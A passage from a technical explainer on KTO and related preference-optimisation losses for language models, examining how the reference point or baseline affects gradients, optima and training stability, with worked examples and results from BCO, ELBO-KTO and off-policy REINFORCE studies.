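If the true reference point is 0, the correct update lowers the parameter, and both answers become less probable. An estimate of 10 produces an update of almost the same size that raises the parameter instead. Both answers then become more probable, and the log-probability of the undesirable one rises twice as fast. The update changes sign when the estimate is about 4.6 nats too high. If the true value is 10 and the code uses 0, the update lowers the parameter when it should raise it.

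Neither answer's own term has changed sign in this example. Even with the right reference point, the desirable answer becomes less probable because the undesirable answer's term is stronger. So the result for a single answer describes only that answer's contribution to the update, and does not guarantee that every desirable answer gains probability at every step.

A simple condition rules out reversal. Let g_i be the gradient of example i, weight included, with the true reference point, and let G be the sum of these gradients over the batch. The error multiplies each g_i by a factor between e^(−β|Δ|) and e^(β|Δ|), so it changes each g_i by at most e^(β|Δ|) − 1 times its length. The batch gradient therefore still points within 90 degrees of G if

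(e^(β|Δ|) − 1) · Σ ‖g_i‖ < ‖G‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A small enough step against the wrong gradient then still lowers the true loss for that batch, with z0 held fixed.

In the example, the weighted lengths are 0.105 and 0.210, for a total of 0.315, and G has length 0.105. The condition holds for errors below 2.9 nats, but the gradient doesn't reverse until 4.6. Part of this gap can be closed. Multiplying every g_i by the same positive number doesn't change the direction of the batch gradient, and dividing out the best common factor replaces e^(β|Δ|) − 1 with the smaller quantity tanh(β|Δ|). This extends the guaranteed range to 3.5 nats. No bound that uses only β, Δ and the lengths can guarantee more, because two answers with the same weighted lengths but much further from the reference point would reverse the gradient at almost exactly that error.

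The less the gradients in a batch cancel, the larger the error needed to reverse their sum, G. If they all point the same way, ‖G‖ equals the sum of their lengths and no error can reverse it. If they cancel so much that ‖G‖ is only a tenth of that sum, the refined condition guarantees that G won't reverse only for errors up to 1.0 nat at β = 0.1.

Partial cancellation does not always mean that a wrong reference point can reverse the gradient. In a batch of 32 gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, G has only 18% of the summed length, yet no error in the reference point can reverse it. Reversal is impossible whenever every g_i points within 90 degrees of G, because changing their positive weights cannot then make the total point away from G. It requires some examples whose gradients point against G. Pairs of similar answers with opposite labels are likely candidates, since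 the same parameter changes often raise the probability of both.

A reversed step also does not show that training ends at the wrong solution, since later batches have other errors and conflicts.

### If gradients flow through the reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues detach z0 "for more stable training" and write that it exists purely to control saturation. If the code did not detach it, each example's gradient would contain ∇ log π_θ(y|x) − ∇z0 in place of ∇ log π_θ(y|x). Let W_D be the sum of the example weights of the desirable answers in the batch, and W_U the sum for the undesirable ones. The batch gradient would gain the extra term

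(W_D − W_U) · ∇z0

This is the gradient of a KL penalty with coefficient W_D − W_U. If the desirable answers have more total weight, training pulls the policy back towards the reference model, as in RLHF. If the undesirable answers have more, the coefficient is negative and training pushes the policy away from the reference model. Raising z0 is then an easy way to lower the loss, because it puts all the undesirable answers further below the reference point without making any of them less probable.

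Class balance therefore determines the sign of the penalty. Early in training, all answers are close to the reference point, so at β = 0.1 each has a weight of about 0.025 · λ. With one desirable answer, ten undesirable answers and λ_D = λ_U = 1, the coefficient is 0.025 − 0.25 = −0.225. Raising λ_D to 10 brings the coefficient to zero, and raising it to 13.3 gives a mild penalty of 0.083. Later in training, the coefficient also depends on how far each group has saturated, so an error in the reference point could change its sign. With z0 detached, class balance still affects which answers dominate the update, but it can't create an overall pull towards or away from the reference model.

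The result for a single answer also fails without detaching z0. Training lowers the loss of a desirable answer by raising r − z0, which it can do even while lowering r, as long as z0 falls faster.

Detaching z0 also weakens the previous section's argument that a rising KL term keeps the policy from raising a desirable answer's reward bluntly. The gradient at a given step now contains nothing that favours a precise change over a blunt one. The KL term rises only when the code recomputes it at the next step. The answer is then still close to the reference point and keeps a high weight, so training continues raising its reward. Any pressure towards precision has to come from other examples, such as undesirable answers that a blunt change would also make more probable.

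*Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* keeps the dependence on z0. Kawata, Oko and colleagues (2025) treat KTO's loss as a function of the whole distribution that an image generator produces and propose minimising it directly, so the derivative also passes through the KL term. Their objective adds a separate KL penalty. Since σ′ never exceeds 0.25, the total coefficient stays positive if the penalty coefficient is above a quarter of their weight for undesirable samples. As printed, their formula multiplies the log-ratio by a constant κ but not the KL term, so with κ = 0.1 the effective reference point would be ten times the KL divergence. Kawata and colleagues ran their experiments with the DPO objective, so they offer no evidence on how KTO trains when the gradient passes through the reference point.

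Another problem is that ordinary training code would differentiate the estimate ẑ0 instead of the KL divergence. The gradient of ẑ0 is the average of ∇ log π_θ over the mismatched pairs, or zero when the clamp is active. Training would make the soup recipe less probable after the tax question when W_D is above W_U, and more probable when W_U is above W_D. Neither change does much to control the policy's distance from the reference model.

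Using answers sampled from the policy would make the KL estimate correct, but its gradient would still be wrong. The average of ∇ log π_θ over the policy's own answers is zero, so differentiating the average log-ratio gives only noise. The true gradient of the KL divergence comes from how the parameters change which answers the policy produces, and automatic differentiation misses this because it treats the sampled answers as fixed.

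### When the KL divergence is a penalty

This mistake has measurable consequences in reinforcement learning, where training relies on the gradient of the KL penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the penalty and two places to put it in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). The first estimator, K1, sums the log-ratio over the tokens. The second, K3, sums u − 1 − log u, where u is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. K3 is never negative and usually less noisy. Both estimators are correct on average over answers sampled from the policy.

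One can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as a detached number that multiplies ∇ log π_θ for the whole answer, or add it to the loss and differentiate through it. The correct gradient is the sum of the gradients from these two placements. With K1, the gradient from the loss placement averages to zero, so the reward placement is correct on its own, but K3 requires both.

In the two-answer example from the first section, the reference model writes A half the time and the policy writes it 80% of the time. Suppose the policy has one parameter, a, and writes A with probability σ(a). The exact gradient of the KL divergence with respect to a is 0.222, so a correct penalty lowers a and moves the policy back towards 50%. The table compares the average gradient in this example with what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained language models on answers from the current policy.

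| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |

Putting K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign here, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. The effect grows as the policy moves away, and if the policy writes A 95% of the time, the gradient is −0.31. Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance cause the collapse. They also show that this gradient equals the correct one minus the gradient K3 produces in the loss, which explains the negative sign in the example.

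The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 7,500 mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers and penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient with both models. K1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty, but it adds noise. Llama became unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. The paper's text describes the Qwen run at 0.1 as stable, but a figure caption lists it as unstable.

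Putting K3 in the loss also gives a biased gradient, but training was stable. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method for language models, uses K3 this way. At each token, the gradient resembles that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from reference model to policy. It still pulls the two models together, as in the example, where the gradient is too large but has the right sign.

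K1 in the reward still gave better final models than K3 in the loss. With a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6.21% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% on the science questions. In another Qwen test, using K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat using it in the loss alone. Shah and colleagues measured the policy's entropy and its divergence from the reference model, but neither measure explained the gap. A correct penalty did not always help. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best.

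KTO detaches its reference point, so the reference point has no gradient that could vanish or point the wrong way. None of the four placements matches this setup. An error in ẑ0 affects KTO's gradient only by changing the example weights, so the collapse with K3 in the reward is not evidence that a bad ẑ0 would make KTO collapse.

KTO's answers, however, do not come from the current policy. Shah and colleagues also tested a milder form of this mismatch by letting the model that wrote the answers lag behind the model in training, which biases all four gradients. Training remained stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, but became unstable with the other two combinations and with no penalty.

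## Finding out whether a wrong baseline changes what the model learns

An error in the reference point changes how much each answer changes the policy, and it can reverse the direction of a whole update. Later updates may correct this. To find out whether they do, we have to look at the policy that minimizes the loss, which training approaches if it runs long enough.

### The optimum for a single answer

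Raters disagree, so the same answer can collect both labels. Let p be the chance that a rater calls a given answer desirable, set λ_D = λ_U = 1, and write u for β · (r − z0). Since 1 − σ(−u) = σ(u), KTO's expected loss for that answer is

p · (1 − σ(u)) + (1 − p) · σ(u) = p + (1 − 2p) · σ(u)

If p is above one half, the factor 1 − 2p is negative, so the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio r rises. The loss keeps falling as r falls if p is below one half, and is flat if p is exactly one half. The reference point z0 does not affect the direction, because σ(u) rises with r for any z0. It affects only how steep the loss is, and therefore how fast training moves.

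Another way to see this is to code the labels as 1 and 0, which makes KTO's loss the absolute difference between σ(u) and the label. The median minimises the expected absolute difference, and the median of a set of ones and zeros is whichever is more common. An answer that 51% of raters approve of therefore has the same optimum as one that 99% approve of.

Unequal weights move the threshold, because training raises an answer's probability if p exceeds λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). If a dataset has ten undesirable labels for every desirable one, setting λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1 puts the threshold at 1/11, which is the share of desirable labels. An answer then gains probability if raters approve it more often than average. An overestimated reference point has much the same effect during training as a larger λ_D, but it does not move this threshold.

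### The majority theorem

In Theorem 4.3 of the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a result of this kind for paired data. A prompt has two possible answers, y_a and y_b. A share p > 1/2 of the preferences favours y_a, and the rest favour y_b. Splitting each preference into two labels means raters in effect approve y_a with probability p and y_b with probability 1 − p. With λ_D = λ_U, the loss therefore falls as the log-ratio of y_a rises and that of y_b falls, so the optimal KTO policy always produces y_a.

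DPO's optimum on the same data also depends on the reference model:

π(y_a) / π(y_b) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(y_a) / π_ref(y_b)

Suppose 60% of the preferences favour y_a, β is 1, and the reference model produces y_a only 10% of the time. The optimal DPO policy's odds of producing y_a are then 1.5 × 1/9, or 1 to 6, so it produces the majority's choice 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor of 1.5 becomes 1.5^10, or about 58, and the policy produces y_a 87% of the time.

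Ethayarajh and colleagues treat the theorem as an advantage of KTO because it implies a better worst case when feedback is contradictory. That is fair if the minority labels are mistakes, but if 40% of people really prefer the other answer, a policy that never produces it loses information that DPO keeps.

The proof treats the two log-ratios as free and the reference point as fixed. If z0 is the exact KL divergence and we minimise the loss over the whole policy, the word "always" is slightly too strong. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the loss is lowest when y_a has a probability of about 99.5%. Beyond that, the rising KL divergence increases the loss more than the further fall in y_b's probability reduces it. Detaching z0 removes the discrepancy, so training keeps pushing y_a towards 100%.

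### A loss with a finite target

A wrong baseline has a different effect if we replace KTO's loss with the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers. The loss is then −log σ(β · (r − δ)) for a desirable answer and −log σ(β · (δ − r)) for an undesirable one, where the offset δ replaces z0. Jung and colleagues train language models this way in Binary Classifier Optimization.

Cross-entropy treats σ(β · (r − δ)) as a forecast of the chance that a rater approves, and the best forecast is p itself. The minimum therefore lies at

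r = δ + logit(p) / β, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the target is 13.9 nats above the offset. If the offset is 5 nats too high, the target is too, and longer training brings the log-ratio closer to the wrong value.

### Two answers, worked through

In a simple example, a prompt has two answers, A and B, and the reference model writes each half the time. Raters approve A 80% of the time and B 20%, both answers appear equally often in the data, and β is 1. If raters approve an answer with reward R with probability σ(R), the rewards are 1.386 for A and −1.386 for B. The normalising constant Z is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.125, and the RLHF-optimal model writes A 94% of the time.

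The cross-entropy target for each answer's log-ratio implies a probability for that answer. The table lists these probabilities and the policy that minimises the loss.

| Offset δ | Implied probability of A | Implied probability of B | A's probability at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.754 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.469 | 3.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

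Only the offset −0.754, or −log Z, gives implied probabilities that add up to one. With the other offsets, no policy can meet both targets, so the minimum is a compromise between them. As the offset rises further, A's probability falls towards 0.80, its share among the desirable labels. Desirable answers are then far below their target and keep their full weight, while undesirable answers have almost no weight, so training turns into supervised fine-tuning on the desirable answers.

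The offset 0.469 is the KL divergence between the 94% policy and the reference model, so a perfect estimate of KTO's reference point would do worse here than no offset. With KTO's own loss, all four values lead to the same policy, which always writes A.

### What the raters compared the answer with

The right offset was −log Z because of how we turned rewards into labels. More generally, let c be the reward of whatever raters have in mind as a comparison, and suppose they approve an answer with probability σ(R(x,y) − c). This is the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed opponent. The first section gave the reward as R(x,y) = β · r(x,y) + β · log Z(x), with r the log-ratio of the optimal policy. Substituting this gives

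logit(p) = β · (r(x,y) − [c/β − log Z(x)])

so the right offset is c/β − log Z(x). Different comparisons give different values:

| Raters compare the answer with | Right offset | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A standard with reward 0 | −log Z(x) | −0.754 |
| The reference model's average reward | −KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt) | −0.754 |
| The optimal policy's average reward | KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) | 0.469 |
| One particular answer, here B | that answer's log-ratio | −2.140 |

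The zero-reward standard and the reference model give the same value here because the reference model's average reward happens to be zero. Comparing with one particular answer gives the difference in rewards inside the DPO loss.

The KL divergence is therefore exactly the right offset for a cross-entropy loss if raters judge each answer against the average output of the fully trained policy. These stricter raters would approve A 54% of the time and B 7% of the time, and training on their labels with an offset of 0.469 does recover the 94% policy.

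Raters probably can't apply that standard, since they usually label the data before training starts. They are more likely to compare an answer with outputs they have already seen. If the reference model wrote those outputs, the right offset is minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive. A clamped estimate can't go below zero, so the closest it can get is zero, which gives 89% in the example instead of 94%.

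Paired data can't reveal what standard the raters had in mind. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to a reward leaves the optimal policy and the pairwise preferences unchanged but generally changes the value people attach to each answer. Anyone who sets an offset for binary data therefore has to know, or guess, what standard the raters used.

In KTO, the raters' strictness affects training through p instead. If they reject each answer to a prompt more than half the time, the loss pushes all of those answers down. Changing z0 can't reverse this, though a larger λ_D can.

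### What the lowest possible loss measures

Both losses can also be read as estimates of how different the desirable and undesirable answers are. Suppose a dataset holds equal numbers of each, and each log-ratio can take any value. The lowest average KTO loss is then (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the shares of desirable and undesirable answers that fall into any one set. The lowest average cross-entropy loss is log 2 − JS, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two groups from their equal mixture.

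In the example, 80% of the desirable answers and 20% of the undesirable ones are A. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.6, so the lowest KTO loss is 0.2. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.193 nats, so the lowest cross-entropy loss is 0.50. Neither minimum depends on the baseline, because the log-ratio, if free to take any value, can absorb any shift in it.

A language model's log-ratios can't take arbitrary values. Even a policy that always writes A gives A a log-ratio of only log 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, KTO's loss at that policy is 0.30 if the reference point is 0, 0.33 if it is 0.469 and 0.44 if it is 2. Because the same policy's loss depends on the reference point, one can't compare the losses of runs that use different reference points.

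### Answers that compete for probability

The limit on the log-ratios also breaks the claim that z0 only affects speed. So far raters have approved A and rejected B, so taking probability from B to give to A lowered both parts of the loss. Suppose instead that they approve A 80% of the time and B 60% of the time. KTO's loss now pushes both answers up, but each can gain only at the other's expense. With β = 1, equal sampling and the same reference model, the minimum depends on the reference point:

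| Reference point | A's probability at KTO's minimum |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 77% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 85% |
| Fixed at 1 | 99.8% |
| Fixed at 1.01 or more | 100% |
| Exact KL divergence, recomputed at every step and detached | 80% |
| The same, plus a constant error of 0.5 nats | 100% |

Training converges where the gradients for A and B cancel. Each gradient contains the factor σ′, and moving z0 changes the ratio of the two factors. In this example, setting the reference point to zero causes a loss of three percentage points, whereas overestimating it by half a nat removes B altogether. This case doesn't arise in Theorem 4.3 because its two answers have approval rates of p and 1 − p, which lie on opposite sides of one half. With three answers, raters could easily approve each of the best two more than half the time.

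Examples from different prompts compete in the same way because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. It can't set each log-ratio separately, so training settles where the weighted gradients from many examples balance, and the weights depend on z0.

Most real datasets have one label per answer, so the observed approval rate p is either 1 or 0. Then logit(p) and the cross-entropy target are both infinite, and if an answer's log-ratio can change independently of the others, the offset affects only how fast it changes. Approval rates between 0 and 1 still matter because a network treats similar answers alike and so averages over their labels. A model large enough to memorise every label would average less.

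In practice, training stops before it reaches these optima. At β = 0.1, a reference point that is 30 nats too high makes every answer's initial gradient 5.5 times smaller. With plain gradient descent and a fixed number of steps, the final policy would therefore stay closer to the reference model, even if the optimum were the same.

### Baselines when the policy writes the answers

Researchers have studied a similar question about policy gradients for much longer. In REINFORCE, the basic method described in the first section, subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the current policy writes the answers (on-policy training). *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) shows that this is because the probabilities of all answers always add up to one.

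A baseline can change the result of training even when it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a reward. They used the natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each update by the probability of the chosen arm. The three arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They computed the baseline that minimises the noise of the gradient, then shifted it up or down by 0.5. The gradient is equally noisy with either shift.

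Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled permanently on the arm with a reward of 0.7, while every run with the higher baseline found the best arm. Chung and colleagues also prove that the minimum-noise baseline can fail in this problem with positive probability, but a noisier baseline succeeds with probability one.

The failures come from a feedback loop. When the baseline is too low, nearly every reward is above it, so the update makes whatever action the policy just took more likely to be taken and reinforced again. In a two-armed problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse arm, more often at larger step sizes.

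KTO trains on a fixed dataset, so its policy does not choose the next examples and this loop cannot start. Chung and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any bounded baseline leads to the best arm if a separate policy chooses the arms and keeps trying each one often enough. But their proof requires importance weights, which KTO does not use. These weights multiply each update by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's.

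### Baselines on fixed data

When a model trains on answers from another source (off-policy data) without importance weights, the average of ∇ log π_θ over those answers is generally not zero, so the baseline changes the average update. Lowering the baseline adds a push towards the data, the same push as in supervised fine-tuning, and raising it adds a push away. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the added term as imitation of an older policy's answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that guaranteeing stability generally requires a baseline as low as the smallest reward.

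The exact limit of this process is known for a policy with a separate parameter for each answer. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the baseline b is below the data's mean reward m, training converges to

π(y) = max(0, μ(y) · (R(y) − b) − τ) / (m − b)

where μ(y) is the share of answer y in the data and τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose A earns 0.8 and B earns 0.2, and each makes up half the data, so that the mean is 0.5. Their theorem then gives:

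| Baseline b | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| −1 | 60% |
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 100%, or 0% if the policy starts below 12.5% |

With on-policy training, the optimum would be 100% in every row. But with a baseline of 0.9, both answers earn less than the baseline, so training pushes both down, and a policy that strongly favours B at the start can end up writing only B.

When there are many possible answers, a baseline becomes risky once it reaches the mean reward. In a bandit with 100 arms and a mean reward of about 0.54, Arnal and colleagues found that the final policy kept a wide range of arms when the baseline was just below the mean, but only one arm when it was above. That arm need not be the best, because the final policy also depends on how often each arm appears in the data. They then repeated the training for 40 rounds, drawing new data from the latest policy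 each time. The policy kept improving with baselines below the mean, as another of their theorems predicts, but stopped improving with baselines at or above it.

A related collapse occurred in language models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on MATH, a dataset of school-level math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An older copy of the model, replaced every 250 steps, wrote eight answers per problem. When the baseline was the mean reward of the eight answers, all seven runs collapsed. Runs with a baseline 0.1 below that mean trained more stably, while runs with a baseline above it collapsed sooner. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern. These experiments used neither a KL penalty nor importance weights.

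The collapse does not carry over directly to KTO. In REINFORCE, if the baseline rises above an answer's reward, training lowers that answer's log-probability instead of raising it, with no limit on how far it can fall. In KTO, the label determines the direction of the update, and saturation weakens the update as the log-ratio moves away from the reference point. But for both methods, when the policy did not generate the training data, there is no general rule that the baseline has no effect on the solution.

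### The one right baseline under a KL penalty

The constant from the two-answer example reappears when the reward includes a KL penalty. The reward of an answer is then R(x,y) − β · r(x,y), which at the RLHF optimum equals β · log Z(x) for every answer to the prompt. A baseline of β · log Z(x) therefore makes every push zero at the optimum, regardless of where the answers came from.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that this is close to the only option. Within a broad class of updates on off-policy data, an update leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if it uses importance weights for whole answers, or combines a KL penalty with a baseline that equals β · log Z(x) at the optimum. The importance weight for a whole answer is a product of one ratio per token, so its variance typically grows exponentially with length, which makes it impractical for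 long texts.

In the two-answer example with rewards of 1.386 and −1.386, the correct baseline is 0.754. This is the correct cross-entropy offset with its sign reversed, because the baseline is subtracted from the reward and the offset from the log-ratio. A baseline of 0 moves the solution towards the evenly split data and gives A a probability of 89% instead of 94%. A baseline of 2 moves it away from the data and gives A a probability of 98%.

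With several answers to the same prompt, we can avoid computing log Z(x) directly, because at the optimum the average of R(x,y) − β · r(x,y) over those answers equals β · log Z(x). Cao and colleagues show that using this average as the baseline is equivalent to minimising the variance of R(x,y) − β · r(x,y) within each prompt.

They also find a use for a deliberately wrong baseline. With the exact average, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the training could produce. Lowering the baseline slightly adds a push towards the data, which protects against answers whose rewards the model overestimates, and the data then need to cover only the policy one wants to match. The amount by which they lower the baseline in their proof shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of prompts n grows. KTO can't simply adopt this method, because its data may have only one answer per prompt,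 and the average over one answer is that answer's own value.

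## Choosing a different baseline

When each prompt has only one answer, a trainer can take the baseline from the whole batch, fix it at zero or train a network to predict it. Other options are to use paired data or change the reference model. These choices differ in the resources they need and in where they centre the loss, and the experiments suggest that the second difference can matter a great deal.

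### The midpoint between the two labels

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses the cross-entropy loss from the previous section. Its offset δ lies halfway between the average log-ratio of the desirable answers and that of the undesirable ones:

δ = ½ · (mean r of the desirable answers + mean r of the undesirable answers)

Every answer stays with its own prompt, so δ needs no extra forward passes. It has no clamp and can be negative.

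Jung and colleagues derive this offset by comparing cross-entropy with DPO. Take a preferred answer with log-ratio r_w and a rejected one with log-ratio r_l, and write a = β · (r_w − δ) and b = β · (r_l − δ). Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the cross-entropy loss for the two answers is

log(1 + e^(−a)) + log(1 + e^b) = log(1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b)

The DPO loss for the same pair is log(1 + e^(b−a)), because δ cancels in the difference. The cross-entropy loss has two extra positive terms inside the logarithm, so it is larger than the DPO loss for any δ, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

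The choice of δ affects only the extra terms, e^(−a) and e^b. Their product is e^(b−a), which does not depend on δ, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting −a = b gives δ = (r_w + r_l)/2. (Jung and colleagues include β in r, which scales both sides alike.)

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has lowered the log-probabilities of both answers relative to the reference model, by 10 nats for the preferred answer and 30 for the rejected one. The DPO loss is 0.13. The weight in the table multiplies β · ∇ log π_θ for each answer.

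| Offset δ | Sum of the extra terms | Cross-entropy loss | Weight, preferred | Weight, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 1.36 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| −20 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With an offset of zero, nearly all of the update goes into raising the preferred answer back towards its original probability, whereas using the midpoint gives both answers equal weight. KTO can't use the midpoint here, because it is −20 and KTO clamps its estimate to zero or above.

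Even at the midpoint, the cross-entropy loss differs from the DPO loss. Substituting δ = (r_w + r_l)/2 turns it into −2 · log σ(β · (r_w − r_l)/2), which is twice the DPO loss with β halved. BCO would therefore be equivalent to DPO with a smaller β if each pair used its own midpoint as δ. In practice, all examples share one δ, which suits a pair only if its midpoint is close to the average.

The right offset in the previous section's two-answer problem was −0.754. At the RLHF-optimal policy, which writes A 94% of the time, the average log-ratio is 0.08 for desirable answers and −1.59 for undesirable ones. The shared midpoint therefore equals the right offset, and BCO's training can settle at this policy. In the harder case, where raters approve A 80% of the time and B 60%, BCO settles at 73% for A, which matches the RLHF optimum to the nearest percentage point. KTO with an exact KL divergence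 ended at 80%.

This works because the midpoint shifts as the policy changes. For a single prompt, the midpoint is exactly right if the KL divergence from the desirable to the undesirable answers equals the divergence in the other direction, and the two are often close. With many prompts, BCO has the same weakness as KTO, because it uses the same δ for every prompt, although log Z(x) varies between them.

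A small batch gives a noisy midpoint, and a batch with only one label gives none. Jung and colleagues therefore use an exponential moving average, which mixes each new batch's value into a running δ. If the new value gets a weight of 0.1 and the batches are independent, the running δ has 23% of the standard deviation of a single-batch estimate. But it lags a steady trend by about nine steps, so if the true midpoint falls by 0.2 nats per step, δ is about 1.8 nats too high.

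The proof also assumes that both answers belong to the same prompt, which binary feedback does not guarantee. Users might approve most recipes and reject most tax advice, and the policy could then lower its loss by making every tax answer less probable. An earlier version of BCO, tested on StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, addressed this by reweighting prompts. A second classifier predicts from the prompt alone how likely a desirable label is, and the loss multiplies each undesirable example by the odds of a desirable label. If 10% of the labels on tax prompts are desirable, each undesirable tax answer counts one ninth, so desirable and undesirable answers carry equal total weight on those prompts. The June 2025 version of the paper omits the reweighting and the tests on those two models.

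### How BCO performed

That version tests Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two paired datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, Jung and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO, KTO, BCO or plain cross-entropy with δ = 0. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the test set. Plain cross-entropy improved on fine-tuning in every case but did worse than DPO. Adding the midpoint raised it to roughly DPO's level. KTO fell short of DPO in most configurations.

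Comparing BCO with plain cross-entropy shows the effect of the baseline, since nothing else differs between them. BCO and KTO also differ in the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy gives nearly full weight to a desirable answer far below the baseline, whereas KTO gives it almost none.

Jung and colleagues attribute KTO's weaker results to its clamp, which keeps the baseline from going below zero. They argue that the average log-ratio over the data has to fall below zero as a policy learns, so the clamp hinders learning. In a KTO run with Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, ẑ0 fell to zero early and stayed there. KTO and plain cross-entropy both ended closer to the reference model than BCO and DPO did.

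This fits the explanation, with two reservations. The distance on those plots is the negative of the average log-ratio over the data, which equals KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) only if the data could have come from the reference model. The second reservation is that BCO's answers were longer, averaging 417 tokens for Llama-3.2-3B on Capybara, compared with 387 for DPO, 324 for plain cross-entropy and 323 for KTO. GPT-4o, the judge, was instructed to ignore length, but if it still favoured longer answers, that would account for some of BCO's lead.

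AlpacaEval 2.0 has a score that corrects for length. Jung and colleagues used it, along with MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, for two instruction-tuned models that they trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with helpfulness scores:

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 8.28 | 20.90 | 26.86 |
| | DPO | 8.17 | 25.99 | 29.50 |
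| | KTO | 8.24 | 23.42 | 27.81 |
| | BCO | 8.32 | 28.61 | 31.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 8.43 | 31.43 | 47.73 |
| | DPO | 8.40 | 30.95 | 47.82 |
| | KTO | 8.30 | 28.25 | 47.76 |
| | BCO | 8.59 | 30.54 | 50.60 |

BCO scored higher than KTO in all six comparisons, but their Arena-Hard intervals, which extend about two points either side, overlap. On AlpacaEval, Qwen scored lower after training with DPO, KTO or BCO than it did before training.

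KTO may also have been at a disadvantage here. Only answers with the top helpfulness score counted as desirable, so 38.65% of the answers were desirable. Jung and colleagues report setting λ_U to 1.58 to correct the imbalance, but when desirable answers are the minority, λ_D should be raised instead. With λ_D at 1, the ratio λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) is 0.40, far below the recommended range of 1 to 4/3. A value of 1.58 would be about right for λ_D, so this could be a misprint. If it isn't, the HelpSteer2 results understate what KTO can do.

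### The mean of the batch

ELBO-KTO, the method in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, uses an even simpler baseline, the mean log-ratio of all the answers in the batch. It keeps KTO's sigmoid loss and does not pass gradients through the mean. Ethayarajh and colleagues had rejected matched pairs because those answers are unusually good or bad for their prompts, but ELBO-KTO uses them to reduce computation.

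A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked answer and fills in many tokens in parallel, so computing an answer's exact probability takes a lot of compute. ELBO-KTO masks random tokens, measures how well the model predicts them and averages the results into an evidence lower bound (ELBO) on the log-probability. It then replaces the log-ratio with the difference between the policy's ELBO and the reference model's. Each example needs four or eight random maskings, and each mismatched pair would need the same number.

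The paper justifies the batch mean with a lemma about noise. Hold the batch fixed and let only the random maskings vary. Let r̂_i be the estimated log-ratio of answer i, b̂ the mean of these estimates, and b any other baseline that all m answers share. Then

r̂_i − b = (r̂_i − b̂) + (b̂ − b)

In every draw, the deviations r̂_i − b̂ add up to zero over the batch. The cross terms in the variance therefore cancel when we average over the answers, which leaves

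average variance of (r̂_i − b) = average variance of (r̂_i − b̂) + variance of (b̂ − b)

The last term can't be negative, so no shared baseline gives less noisy differences than the batch mean.

However, b̂ + 50 gives the same variance as b̂, because adding a constant doesn't change a variance. The lemma therefore doesn't determine where the baseline should be. It singles out b̂ only if we also require the baseline to equal the exact batch mean on average, which assumes the answer. The lemma also doesn't account for the noise from sampling the examples in the batch.

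The reduction in noise is also small. If the maskings are independent across answers, using the batch mean instead of a baseline of zero multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/m. In the experiments m was 8, so the standard deviation fell by about 6%.

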